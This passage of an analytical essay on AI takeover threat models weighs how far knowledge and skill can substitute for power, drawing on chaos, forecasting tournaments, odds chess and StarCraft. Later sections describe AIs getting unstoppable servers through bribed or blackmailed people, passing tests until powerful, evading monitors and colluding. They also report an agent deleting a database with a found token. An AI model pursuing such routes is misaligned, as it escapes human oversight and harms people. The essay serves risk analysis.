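bounces. A camera accurate to a tenth of a millimetre gives $N\approx3.3$, and one accurate to the width of an atom gives $N\approx11.9$. The second camera is a million times as precise and adds fewer than nine bounces. Beyond that, Heisenberg's uncertainty principle gets in the way, because fixing the ball's position more exactly makes its speed less certain.

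The limit applies to a player who launches the ball and then can't touch it. With each bounce, the player loses $\log_2 5\approx2.3$ bits of information about where the ball is. Touchette and Lloyd's result on chaotic systems implies that a player who could watch the ball and nudge it after every bounce would need at least 2.3 new bits each time, which a cheap camera can supply. With firm enough nudges, the player could keep the ball between the disks for hours without predicting more than one bounce ahead.

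### Planning around chaos

In weather, the standard example of chaos, small errors grow exponentially. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) puts the limit of useful forecasts at about 10 days, while the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* puts it at about 15. Beyond that limit, historical averages predict the weather better than any simulation.

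Chaos rules out some elaborate stories about a superintelligence. In one that AI Impacts calls ridiculous, an AI says something that slightly changes your tone of voice with the next person you meet. This starts a chain of events that no human could follow, ending with factories that kill everyone. No system could foresee such a chain, because at some point the outcome would depend on details too fine to measure.

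AI Impacts also applies the argument to manipulation. Groups of nerve cells can behave chaotically, with errors growing large in less than a second. Where that happens, even a perfect copy of someone's brain would soon behave differently from the original. An AI therefore couldn't find the most effective sentence by trying thousands of them on a simulated dam operator. This argument is much weaker than the pinball calculation, because nobody has shown which kinds of behaviour depend on the chaotic parts of the brain. The operator's nerve cells may be unpredictable from one second to the next, but much of his behaviour, such as when he arrives for his shift, can still be predictable. Manipulation also doesn't require a simulation, since con artists deceive people without one.

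The usual reply to these arguments is that a capable planner avoids relying on anything it can't predict. According to AI Impacts, professional pinball players do this by catching the ball on a flipper and aiming it at a ramp that scores points and returns it to the flipper, so it seldom enters the chaotic part of the board. A general who can't forecast the weather a month ahead can bring waterproof boots. Someone with enough control over a process may not have to predict it, because force can sometimes remove the chaos. A double pendulum, one rod hanging from the end of another, swings chaotically, but it can stay upright if its pivot vibrates fast enough.

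A planner also needs only to predict better than its opponents. If an AI can foresee eight bounces and people can foresee four, a limit of twelve doesn't protect people. Chaos limits human predictions too, yet people have reached the Moon and wiped out other species.

Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argue that extra skill matters most in short-term work, where detailed prediction is possible, and less in long-term work, where people rely on rules of thumb. Their evidence includes Swedish data in which doctors, lawyers and economists have higher cognitive abilities than mayors, members of parliament and chief executives. If they are right, the limits on prediction are more reassuring, because a chief executive with AI advisers might run a company about as well as a much more intelligent machine. AI Impacts thinks this is unlikely. The Swedish data could mean that chief executives also need other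 qualities, such as charisma. People also do many things badly that are not inherently unpredictable, so a machine could still do them better.

### Consequences too far away to compute

Knowing all the relevant facts does not guarantee knowing what follows from them. Many theories of knowledge assume that it does, which philosophers call the problem of logical omniscience. Aaronson (2011) argues in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* that a computer could in principle solve almost every problem people care about, so the important question is usually how long the calculation takes.

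For example, a computer could look for a proof of a mathematical statement by checking every string of 1,000 bits. There are $2^{1000}$ such strings, and Aaronson notes that the universe would decay into black holes and radiation before the computer finished. A computer a thousand times as fast could handle strings only about ten bits longer in the same time, so, as with the pinball, a huge improvement in equipment makes very little difference.

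A better method can make much more difference. Multiplying two $n$-digit numbers by the school method takes about $n^2$ steps. Recovering two primes from their product takes roughly $2^{n^{1/3}}$ steps by the fastest method Aaronson describes, which soon becomes impractical as the numbers get longer. Much of the encryption on the internet depends on this difference. A real version of the reading system might therefore collect every message in a country and be unable to read most of them. But no one has proved that factoring is hard, and a skilled enough system might find a faster method.

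On 2 December 2026, three American security agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some encryption in current use (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat. A few days earlier, Anthropic had published a theoretical attack on structured lattices, a type of mathematics used in newer encryption. The company expected no practical consequences for today's security but had less long-term confidence in structured lattices. The attack doesn't affect RSA, the widely used system based on factoring.

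NIST (2026), the American standards agency, remained confident in its new encryption standards, though it told organisations to adopt them faster and called for a fresh look at its projections. Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, quotes experts who see no evidence that AI has cracked modern encryption. Encryption therefore still limits what can be known for now, but this limit is less secure than the pinball limit because greater skill can weaken it.

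### People who react to being predicted

Investors, unlike a pinball, can react to predictions about what they will do. If share prices always rose on Fridays, people would buy on Thursdays, and prices would rise then instead. AI Impacts suggests that markets are "anti-inductive" for this reason, because a pattern tends to disappear once people find it. The bank run was the opposite case, since the forecast brought about what it predicted.

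People can also make themselves unpredictable on purpose. If a footballer secretly tosses a coin to decide which way to shoot a penalty, a goalkeeper who has read his diary will still guess right only half the time. People can withhold information too. For example, ministers who know that a machine reads their messages can meet in a park and write nothing down.

Like the driver in Chicken, people can respond this way only if they know that something is predicting them. Being predicted also has to matter enough to them that they change their habits, and few people choose at random when to leave work.

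### How much a mind could infer from very little

These limits may look less important if a superior mind can make up for missing data by reasoning. Yudkowsky defends this idea in *That Alien Message* (2008), a story in which scientists learn a lot from a small part of a signal from space. The signal arrives at one bit per second, and after 16,384 bits (two kilobytes), or about four and a half hours, it approximately starts to repeat itself. When the bits are split into groups of 32, the 513th group differs from the first in only 6 places, whereas two unrelated groups would differ in about 16. The scientists conclude that the data form a grid 512 groups wide, and guess that it is a picture. They then notice that values change less along the rows than down the columns, which an ordinary flat picture wouldn't explain, so they have to reconsider their guess.

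Yudkowsky goes much further. He claims that a superintelligence watching an apple fall through a webcam would consider general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, as a hypothesis by the third frame, and might guess it from one frame if it could see a bent blade of grass. The blogger and computational physicist titotal considers this wrong or at least misleading.

A system could learn very little about gravity from three frames of a falling apple. The frames give three positions, and some curve of constant acceleration fits any three positions exactly. The system would need a fourth frame, or some other clue such as motion blur, even to test whether the acceleration is constant. Relativity would be far harder to detect. At 30 frames a second, an apple released at the first frame falls about 2.2 cm by the third. Relativistic effects near the Earth's surface are smaller than one part in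 a billion, so they would change this distance by roughly a seventh of an atom's width. Newton's theory fits the video as well as relativity does and is much simpler to write down.

Yudkowsky could accept all of this, because he claims only that the system would consider relativity, perhaps without preferring it to Newton's theory. But if the data can't distinguish a hypothesis from its rivals, the system doesn't yet have knowledge it can safely act on. The claim still matters, because people probably use evidence inefficiently, and a better reasoner could narrow down the possibilities with much less of it.

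This helps a system more with laws than with particular facts. Every falling apple is evidence of gravity, so a system that misses it in one video can find it in the next. But a man asleep in a warehouse leaves hardly any evidence outside it. With enough skill, the factory system might work out from its blurred cameras how buildings collapse, but however skilled it was, it couldn't work out who is inside a building that no camera can see.

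### AI forecasters in 2026

Forecasting tournaments provide some of the best evidence about how far skill improves prediction. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuasion or at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. They argued that such events involve a lot of unavoidable randomness, which leaves little room for improvement.

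Metaculus, a forecasting website, regularly compares a team of the ten best AI bots with a team of professional forecasters, or Pros, whom it selects for their track records. Wilson (2026) gives the bots' scores so far in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*. A score of zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the Pros did better.

| Season | Bot team's score | Pros significantly ahead? |
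|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

On a yes-or-no question, the score is 100 times the natural logarithm of a ratio, which is the probability the bots gave to the true outcome divided by the probability the Pros gave it. A score of −20 means the bots gave the true outcome about 18 per cent less probability than the Pros did, and −0.26 means about a quarter of one per cent less. The best individual people still outperform the best individual bots. Pros took the top four places in the summer ranking and six of the top ten, down from nine in the spring. Most bots are also much worse than the best ones, since a team of all 274 scored −12.08.

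In a different competition, the Metaculus Cup, an AI won for the first time in September 2026, and other AIs came second and fifth. One man in Texas built the winner and, according to the Hindustan Times, spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. The people it beat were not necessarily the world's best forecasters.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* similarly reports that, in July 2026, several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of accurate forecasts. One system, from Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters on questions taken from prediction markets. In an earlier post, *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, the institute had expected overall parity in November 2026, with an uncertainty range of almost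 two years.

However, the institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and uses statistics to estimate how they would do on later questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* compares this to a race that one side left two years ago. Good Judgment has a financial interest in the comparison because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but the institute also admits that the comparison becomes less reliable with time. The Metaculus results are better evidence that the gap has nearly closed, because both teams answer the same new questions.

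Robert de Neufville, a skilled forecaster, wrote in 2025 that language models couldn't compete with the best people on social and political questions. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he now considers AI close to human performance, though he also works with a company that makes AI forecasters.

Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction has held so far, because the bots have matched a team of experts but not outperformed it. If the bots' scores stay near zero while the underlying models keep improving, that would be good evidence that bots and experts have both reached the limit of what anyone can predict, but two seasons are too few to tell. The tournaments also mix geopolitics with sport, technology and business, so they don't test the prediction directly.

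Some AI forecasters also make money by betting that markets are wrong. The Hindustan Times reports that the company FutureSearch made 6 per cent on $100,000 between June and September, and that a developer at another company turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months. The second result is one of the best in the history of the betting site Kalshi, so luck may explain much of it. Still, such profits suggest that the crowd had not reached the limit of what can be predicted. The profits should shrink as more bots look for the same mistakes.

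AI forecasters have shown much less ability on the questions a planner would most like to ask. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* explains that a planner needs to know what would happen if it took some action. About a year before it was published, AI systems had done significantly worse on such conditional questions than on ordinary ones, and researchers are still preparing a better test. Nobody has tested AI forecasts over decades. Human and AI forecasters have also repeatedly underestimated AI itself. In the summer of 2026, they gave it a 5 per cent chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous maths problems, before the end of the year, and it has since solved one.

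For a threat model, the cost of a forecast may matter as much as its accuracy. A forecast from superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while one from FutureSearch costs a few dollars and takes ten minutes. Hiring superforecasters to assess each of 50,000 officials would be too expensive for any government, but a machine could make all 50,000 forecasts in a morning.

The reading system would also have information that none of these forecasters had. A system that has read a minister's resignation letter can easily predict whether he will resign by Friday, which is hard for someone who only follows the news. Access to private messages may therefore allow a system to avoid some of the error that Narayanan and Kapoor consider unavoidable.

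### Which kinds of harm need a forecast

Many routes to catastrophe depend on knowing present facts rather than predicting the distant future. A thief needs the current password to steal from an account. A blackmailer needs an existing secret and a rough idea of how the victim will react this week. To get a dam opened tonight, the reading system needs to know who is on shift and what that person would believe about the water level. Chaos and the difficulty of long-range forecasting offer little protection against such attacks, though keeping facts unwritten and messages encrypted might offer more.

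The factory system's most destructive actions need even less foresight, since explosives flatten a building whether or not the system knows what is inside.

Long-range prediction matters when a system has to act once and not intervene again. The flood plan with 200 changes would require it if the system meant the plan to drown a town ten years later, after the engineers had stopped checking. The system would have to foresee the weather, the repairs and the next government's budget. It could make the plan less dependent on these, for example by weakening a dam so that any large flood would break it. It would then know roughly what would happen but not when, which is enough only if the timing doesn't matter.

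A plan that lasts years is much easier for a system that can keep correcting it, like the player who nudges the ball after every bounce. Both systems lack something they need to do this. The factory system can act at any moment, but its stock count arrives a day late, so it may be correcting yesterday's error. The reading system sees the error at once but must find somebody willing to make each correction.

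## How far skill makes up for weak resources: evidence from games

In odds chess, the stronger player starts without some pieces. Players have long used this handicap to make uneven games interesting, and it also shows how much skill it takes to make up for a known lack of resources.

They measure skill by Elo rating. If one player's rating is $D$ points above the other's, the stronger player's expected score, counting a win as 1 and a draw as a half, is

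$$E=\frac{1}{1+10^{-D/400}}.$$

A lead of 400 points therefore gives an expected score of about 91 per cent. The highest rating any person has reached is 2,882.

### An amateur with an extra queen

In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?* (2023), titotal described playing the chess engine Stockfish 14 with various handicaps. titotal, an amateur, was rated about 1,100 and Stockfish about 3,549, so the Elo formula gives titotal roughly one chance in 1.3 million of winning on equal terms.

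With Stockfish's queen missing, titotal won nine games out of ten. With two bishops missing, each side won two games. With a rook missing, titotal needed about 20 games to get a draw and about 30 more to get a win. Stockfish won every game with only a knight missing.

titotal's method was to avoid obvious blunders and exchange pieces whenever possible. By the usual count (a pawn is worth 1, a knight or bishop 3, a rook 5 and a queen 9), a player without a queen starts with 30 points against 39. If both sides lose all their knights and bishops, the count becomes 18 against 27, so the human's advantage grows from 30 to 50 per cent. The engine also has fewer pieces left to set traps with. An extra rook is harder to use because it starts in a corner and often does little until late in the game.

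titotal concluded that a large enough lead in resources can defeat any level of skill. The experiment supports this, but it underestimated how large the lead has to be, because Stockfish was not designed to play from a losing position.

### Engines that expect mistakes

An ordinary chess engine assumes that its opponent will find the best reply. Suppose it is a queen down and can set a trap that a person would escape only one time in ten. If the engine looks far enough ahead to find the escape, it treats the trap as worthless, even though the trap would usually work against a person. Grandmaster Sadler explains that in odds chess, keeping up the tension matters much more than playing the best moves.

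The volunteers who develop Leela, an open-source chess engine, adapted it to give odds, which means playing with a material handicap. Kaufman, a grandmaster who runs the odds-playing bots on his home computers, describes the project in *One million games by LeelaOddsBots*. The team began with a setting called contempt, which improved Leela's play when giving odds. They then trained new neural networks on 100,000 to 500,000 games each, in which Leela played a piece down against programs that imitate people. The networks learned which moves people tend to miss.

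*Search-contempt* (Joshi, 2025) introduced a further improvement. The engine searches its own moves as deeply as it can. It searches its opponent's moves briefly, then fixes the probability it assigns to each reply, even if a longer search would show that the reply is bad. Joshi tested the method at queen odds against a fixed opponent.

| Positions searched per move | Wins with ordinary search | Wins with search-contempt |
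|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23% | 37% |
| 800 | 35% | 58% |
| 20,000 | 25% | 82% |

Beyond a certain point, the ordinary search did worse the more it calculated, because it found the answers to its own tricks. The new search kept improving with more calculation. Against people online, the new search added about 150 rating points.

Much of this progress came from a better model of the opponent, which the engine's developers got from records of human games. Gorman and Armstrong would call this knowledge of people's irrationalities. So although both players see the whole board, the engine also benefits from information it gained before the game.

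*Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (Marcogio9, 2024) reports an early result at knight odds. One of the new networks scored 83 per cent against the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman, with 14 wins, 2 draws and 2 losses. An older engine, Komodo Dragon, had scored 33 per cent in three matches against grandmasters, with 3 wins, 8 draws and 10 losses. The opponents differed and Lenderman's match was unofficial, but the gap is too large for that to explain much of it.

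### A rook down in Jerusalem

The best test with slow games took place on 29 November 2025, when 19 strong players met at a club in Jerusalem to play Leela online. According to Lc0's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem*, wins and draws earned prize money, and most players used real boards. Each player had 90 minutes, plus 30 seconds a move. Leela moved at blitz speed (a few minutes a side) and played up to 12 games at once on a home computer.

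Leela started 31 of the games without a rook. It won 18, drew 8 and lost 5, scoring 22 out of 31, or 71 per cent. Its opponents had an average rating of 2,166. By the Elo formula, a 71 per cent score corresponds to a lead of about 155 points, so Leela's performance rating was 2,321. That is above the 2,300 required for the title of FIDE Master, a level very few club players reach.

The true figure may be higher, because 12 of the 17 people who played at rook odds were between 12 and 23 years old, and young players often improve faster than their ratings rise. Leela also had a higher performance rating against the titled players, 2,417. It plays as if its opponent is strong enough to score 50 per cent, so it often allows an early draw by repetition, which weaker players accept and stronger ones decline.

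Nobody beat Leela with an accuracy below 97 per cent, as measured by Stockfish, and some people lost with 90 to 92 per cent. The 97 per cent figure is partly circular as evidence that a person with an extra rook has to play almost perfectly, because the accuracy score depends on how much each move reduces a player's winning chances. Someone who starts with a winning position and keeps it will get a high score almost automatically. The losses are more informative, because they show that a few small errors in a complicated position can erase a whole rook's advantage.

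The Leela Chess Zero (Lc0) project estimates that in a slow game, a human rated about 2,400 would be an even match for Leela if it started without a rook, and one rated about 2,600 if it started without a knight. If so, a player rated 2,800 would score about 91 per cent against Leela without its rook. The best human players can still win with enough of an advantage in resources and enough time.

### How much time is worth

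With less time, grandmasters usually lose to Leela even with an extra rook. In blitz games at rook odds, mostly with three minutes a side plus two seconds a move, Leela won 39, drew 11 and lost 9 against grandmasters in the world's top 50. Its performance rating was 2,909, nearly 600 points higher than in Jerusalem. Leela plays quickly either way, so the difference comes mainly from the humans' time to think. By Lc0's estimates for slow games, an extra rook instead of an extra knight is worth only about 200 points, so time to think helped the humans about three times as much as the larger handicap did.

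Kaufman (2025) reports in *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!* that Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best blitz players, lost 14–2 to the chess engine Leela even though it started each game without a knight. Other top-50 players had scored only 4 per cent in 80 games against the same version. Nakamura lost again, by 9.5 to 4.5, when Leela started without a rook, a handicap he had expected to make more of a difference (Kaufman, 2025, *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*).

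*Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (Lc0, 2026) describes a March 2026 challenge in which Kaufman offered $300 to the first titled player to beat Leela over 30 consecutive blitz games, with Leela missing a queen and the human a knight. Leela scored over 86 per cent in the first 300 games against strong opponents, so Kaufman allowed an extra second per move. Beating Leela took more than 70 moves on average, so the extra seconds added up. Only Jeffery Xiong, whose blitz rating is over 2,700, then won the challenge, by 20 to 14 after a losing first day. A second challenge, with both of Leela's knights missing, opened on 21 March, and Kaufman again expected only someone of about Xiong's strength to win.

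In *Queen for Knight challenge*, Whittington (2026) objected that blitz results prove little because people make careless errors at that speed. Kaufman agreed that a bot's rating would be several hundred points lower in long games, but said it is easier to cheat undetected in long online games. Jerusalem is therefore better evidence, despite having only 31 games.

*Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* suggests that the million or so games Leela's odds bots have played online exaggerate the engine's strength. People who start winning tend to stop or choose a harder handicap, while people who keep losing carry on. Many copy Leela's fast pace, and some may resign early because the games are unrated and a rematch is always available. One user played more than a thousand games and visibly distorted the results for a whole rating group. The prize challenge was biased in the other direction, since many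 people could make repeated attempts and only one had to succeed.

### Acting faster and seeing more in StarCraft

Chess players take turns, so a fast player can't make extra moves. In StarCraft II, a video game in which each side builds an economy and an army, players all act at once and see only part of the map. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues presented AlphaStar, a program that plays the game, in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2019). It outranked 99.8 per cent of ranked human players. The researchers limited it to 22 actions in any five seconds, then tested other limits in a simplified setup with one map and less training. On their rating scale, a program that never acts scores 0.

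| Actions allowed, relative to the usual limit | Rating |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| 10% | 1,145 |
| 25% | 1,419 |
| 50% | 1,536 |
| 100% | 1,540 |
| 200% | 1,411 |
| Unlimited | 1,392 |

Halving the number of actions the agent could take made almost no difference. Allowing only a tenth lowered its rating by 395 points, which reduced its expected score against the normal version to about 9 per cent. That agent was still rated 542 points above the game's built-in "elite" opponent. Skill made up for most of the missing actions, but skill was useless without any actions, just as knowledge was useless to the system that couldn't turn a valve.

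The agents with more actions did worse, possibly because they spent their training perfecting small manoeuvres instead of learning varied strategies. This result shows how extra actions affected learning, not whether they would harm a program that had already learned to play well.

In a separate test, agents trained only to imitate people played the built-in opponent. They won 87 per cent of games when they saw the map through a movable camera, as people do, and 96 per cent without that restriction. The wider view removed more than two thirds of their failures to win. We can't tell from this whether seeing more helps more than acting more, because the agents and opponents differed from those in the other test. The camera also restricts actions, since Vinyals and colleagues explain that an agent can only place buildings where the camera is pointing.

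Information had a larger effect during training. Part of the program estimates who is winning, and the agent learns from its estimates. When that part also received what the opponent saw, the agent's average win rate was 82 per cent, compared with 22 per cent without it. The agent never had the opponent's view in real matches, so the improvement came from what it had learned in training.

AlphaStar's results against people are harder to break down this way. AI Impacts' *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* warns that a simple count of actions per minute leaves out mouse accuracy, camera control and the difference between actions in and out of combat.

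### Chess in the fog

In Fog of War chess, each player sees only their own pieces and the squares those pieces can move to. A player wins by capturing the enemy king, and gets no warning when moving their own king into danger. *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2026) describes Obscuro, a program that plays the game better than any person.

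A player may have to consider a million possible positions (about 20 bits of uncertainty), and sometimes a billion. Obscuro keeps a list of every position that fits what it has seen. It takes a random sample of at most a few hundred, works out good strategies for both sides, and extends the most relevant lines of play until its time runs out. It then sometimes chooses at random among its two or three best moves, to make its play harder to predict.

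Running on ordinary consumer hardware, Obscuro beat the top-ranked human player 16–4 and won 97 of 100 games against other people. More thinking time helped, but with diminishing returns. With an eighth of a second, it scored 56.4 per cent against a copy of itself that had a sixteenth, but with 16 seconds it scored only 52.3 per cent against a copy that had 8. The eight doublings from a sixteenth of a second to 16 seconds, a 256-fold increase, gained it roughly 240 rating points in total, about the same as its margin over the best human.

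This is good evidence that skill helps a player act well on incomplete information. But both players had incomplete information, so we can infer little from it about a match between an ignorant player and an informed one. A more direct test of power against knowledge, which none of these matches provided, would pair two equally skilled programs, one with all its pieces but a view of only part of the board, the other with a full view but no queen.

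### From the board to the world

Players in odds chess differ in skill, whereas a fair comparison of the factory system and the reading system has to hold skill equal. Odds chess is more relevant to how either system would do against people. A government that found a hostile AI early might have an enormous lead in resources, like an amateur with an extra queen. The odds engines show that such a lead is less safe than it looks, especially against an opponent that has studied how people make mistakes.

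The ratings don't transfer to a conflict with an AI, because nobody knows what the equivalent of a queen would be. titotal points out that outnumbered generals have won many battles, and thinks that secrets, new technology and betrayal would favour the more intelligent side in the real world. On the other hand, an AI might depend on its opponents for electricity, whereas Leela's opponents on Lichess could not cut off its power.

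The methods that work for human chess players may be more useful than the ratings. Players with extra pieces do better when they simplify the position and have time to think. Knight Capital's staff could not simplify their situation and had no time to think when their trading program went wrong.

People can also learn from defeat in chess, whereas a catastrophe might not allow a second attempt. titotal lost dozens of games before winning one at rook odds, and Xiong lost on his first day.

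Finding something an AI does badly would not be enough to make people safe. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)* gives the example of a fortress, a position in which one side has extra pieces but no way to break through. A beginner can see that the game is a draw, while Stockfish rates the side with more pieces as winning. Stockfish still beats every human player, because such positions are rare. A person who could steer the game into one would have a defence, but few people can do that against a much better player.

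The greatest difference is that the rules of chess are fixed. The weaker side can't recruit allies or buy more pieces, and it can add to its strength only by getting a pawn across the board. An AI that started with little direct power might acquire money, machines or allies, and its handicap would then shrink.

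## Whether knowledge can be turned into power, and power into knowledge

A threat model that describes an AI as informed but weak could quickly go out of date if the AI can acquire the resources it lacks. If AIs could quickly use knowledge to gain power and power to gain knowledge, the reading system and the factory system would end up much alike, and it would matter little which one people had built.

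### Why an informed system might not stay weak

Suppose the reading system wants a server that its owners can't switch off. Four conditions have to hold for it to succeed. First, it has to know a way to get one. It may have read, for example, that a bookkeeper at a shipping firm has gambling debts and that nobody checks the computing bills he pays. Second, its message has to reach the bookkeeper, and he has to agree to help. Third, the system needs a reason to go to the trouble. Fourth, nobody can find out and stop it before the server is running. People who expect an informed system to gain power think all four conditions would probably hold if the system were skilled enough.

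Near-total access to information helps a system most with finding a way to gain power, since it has read the mail of a country's many careless bookkeepers. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argue that a capable AI would also have many ways to gain power. In *How will AIs be able to affect us if they’re digital?*, part of the book's online supplement, they say that an AI with internet access can do anything a remote worker or hacker can do from a computer. It can also get people to act for it by paying, blackmailing, tricking or simply asking them. They compare this with crime bosses who ran their empires from prison. They also mention an AI that drew hundreds of people to a nonexistent Halloween parade without trying to, and the many users who protested when OpenAI turned off ChatGPT-4o.

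These examples are fairly weak evidence. People who turn up for a parade already want to see one, and demanding a chatbot's return takes only a few minutes. A crime boss usually built his organisation before his arrest, so his case shows that someone can keep power by sending messages, not that they can gain it from nothing that way. Yudkowsky and Soares, however, are worried about hypothetical AIs that would be smarter than humanity collectively, not about any that exist, as an article in Lawfare notes.

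Carlsmith, like Turner and colleagues, thinks a system might seek power because power helps with a wide range of goals. A system whose only goal is to sort documents could sort more of them with more servers, and none if someone switched it off. It therefore has a reason to get more servers and to prevent people from switching it off, even if it doesn't value power for its own sake.

An AI's reason to attempt a takeover may not be good enough. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Carlsmith considers a world where many actors share power and people have partly succeeded in shaping an AI's values. In that world, he says, we have to ask what the AI would gain from a takeover, how likely it is to succeed and how good its alternative is. If success is worth 1 to the AI, failure is worth 0 and carrying on as before is worth 0.6, it should try only when its chance of success is above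 60 per cent.

Carlsmith's argument requires a system to have advanced capability as well as strategic awareness of what gaining power would do. To have advanced capability, the system must outperform the best people at some tasks that bring significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, military strategy, engineering, hacking or persuasion. He adds that the system must make and carry out plans based on its model of the world, and a system that can only answer questions may still qualify. The reading system's files would give it much of the awareness but not the capability, because having information about a task doesn't by itself make a system good at it.

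In 2021 Carlsmith put the chance of an existential catastrophe of this kind by 2070 at about 5 per cent. He gave his first premise, that such systems become possible and affordable by then, 65 per cent, which leaves about 8 per cent for the other five premises together. A year later he had raised the total to more than 10 per cent. He calls the estimate unstable and stresses how much can go wrong between seeking power and getting it. How much money a system can make depends on where it starts, and how much it can hack depends on the defences of the time. Laboratories and factories take a long time to build and are hard to hide.

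### Copies and repeated attempts

Holden Karnofsky argues in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (Cold Takes, 2022) that an AI wouldn't need superhuman skill to defeat humanity if there were enough copies of it. Training a model takes far more computing power than running it. Using estimates by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, Karnofsky calculates that whoever trained the first human-level AI could use the same computers to run several hundred million copies for about a year, equal to 5 to 10 per cent of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money to rent more computers and run more copies.

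Karnofsky thinks the AIs could get around attempts to unplug their servers by finding people to buy property and rent servers for them, or by deceiving a company about what its own servers were doing. He deliberately leaves out motive and asks what would happen if AIs, for whatever reason, worked together against humanity. His argument therefore supports the other three conditions but assumes the one about motive.

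Copies also need computers to run on, and the reading system controls none. In Karnofsky's main scenario, people run the copies because they are profitable. In that scenario, people willingly take the first and largest step in turning the system's knowledge into power.

How often a system can try matters as much as how good each attempt is. Suppose that each attempt to gain power succeeds with probability $s$, gets the system caught and switched off with probability $d$, and otherwise changes nothing. A system that keeps trying will eventually succeed with probability

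$$P=\frac{s}{s+d}.$$

If both probabilities are 1 per cent, the system wins half the time, although any single attempt will almost certainly fail. To keep its overall chance of success down to 1 per cent, the defenders must make it 99 times as likely to be caught on each attempt as to succeed. Knowledge changes both probabilities, because a well-informed system can choose the bookkeeper who will agree and avoid the one who will call the police.

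The formula treats every attempt alike, but people may learn from the failures. Carlsmith expects them to respond to alarming incidents with product recalls, new laws and perhaps international bans, and he notes that they have already held back from human cloning and some uses of nuclear power. Such responses would raise $d$ over time. He also thinks people could learn the wrong lesson. If developers penalise a system for lying, it may learn to avoid only the lies they can detect. Attempts would then become rarer and harder to spot, and the developers might conclude they had solved the problem.

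### Whether people can block the first step

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path to disaster into two steps. First, an AI's growing capability gives it power, and second, its growing power leads to people losing control of it. They accept that capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, but they think people can block the first step, so that even a very capable AI never holds enough power to cause a catastrophe. In their account, those who worry about superintelligence have given up on blocking that step and hope instead to give powerful AI the right goals.

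Most of Narayanan and Kapoor's methods come from older kinds of engineering. Under the principle of least privilege, a program gets access only to what its task requires. Circuit breakers stop a system automatically when it passes a limit. Knight Capital had none between its overfull account and its trading program. Auditors can examine a system before and during its use, and designers can make its actions reversible. Least privilege applies to information as well as machines. No ordinary task requires every message in a country, so an organisation that followed the principle would never build the reading system.

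Narayanan and Kapoor also rely on the way organisations adopt technology. If a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible ignores traffic laws or steals the paperclips, its owner will shut it down long before anyone puts it in charge of a factory. They see the same pattern in self-driving cars. Waymo, which was cautious, leads the market, while Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit.

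Carlsmith agrees that hardly anyone would knowingly deploy a system that behaves like the paperclip robot, but he worries about systems that pass the tests. A test shows how a system behaves while it has little power, and a system that seeks more power has a reason to behave well until it gets it. Narayanan and Kapoor regard such deception as an important but ordinary engineering problem. Defenders can inspect the system's internals, an advantage attackers usually lack against defenders, and can use other AIs to monitor it.

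Much of the dispute is about whether those other AIs can be trusted. If ten monitors each catch half of all attempts and their errors are independent, only about one attempt in a thousand gets past all ten, but if they are copies of one model with the same blind spot, ten catch no more than one. Karnofsky assumes a worse case, in which the AIs people rely on for help would join the attack. Narayanan and Kapoor never consider such a coalition in detail, and Karnofsky's post doesn't show that one would form.

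The incidents with AI agents suggest that people can block the first step but often don't. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database used an access token it had found on the disk. A company that took least privilege seriously wouldn't have left the token there. Narayanan and Kapoor exclude military AI from their analysis, although an army could give a system more direct power in one decision than most companies could in years.

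### Power that depends on other people

In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, Dwarkesh Patel (2026) doubts that skill brings much power. Intelligence is often defined as the ability to achieve one's goals across a wide range of domains. By that definition, he says, Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived. If intelligence means something more like handling abstract concepts, the most powerful people don't have the most of it, since physicists don't run the world.

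Patel argues that power comes mostly from having the authority and trust to get a lot of people to work with you. An American president is powerful because hundreds of millions of people consider his government legitimate, not because he can outthink them. Patel thinks games such as Go and Diplomacy mislead people about this because their rules reward strategic reasoning. Odds chess has the same bias, since a chess player doesn't need anyone's trust.

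Patel also distinguishes individuals from groups. Drawing on the economist Garett Jones, he says that a person's IQ is only modestly correlated with their income, while a country's average IQ is strongly correlated with how well the country does. He thinks this is because clever people benefit those around them. Some of the causation may run the other way, since richer countries also feed and school their children better. His example is Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine and died in poverty, while Britain, which had many such inventors, built an empire. An article in Fortune (2026) makes a similar point about discovery, arguing that without Darwin the world would have had natural selection from Wallace.

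In *Isn't intelligence overrated?*, Yudkowsky and Soares answer this kind of objection by defining intelligence broadly, as whatever separates humans from mice. This includes charisma as well as mathematical ability, because both come from the brain. The broader definition deals with the physicists but not with authority, which isn't in anybody's brain. A new president gains command of an army at noon on inauguration day without having to learn anything new.

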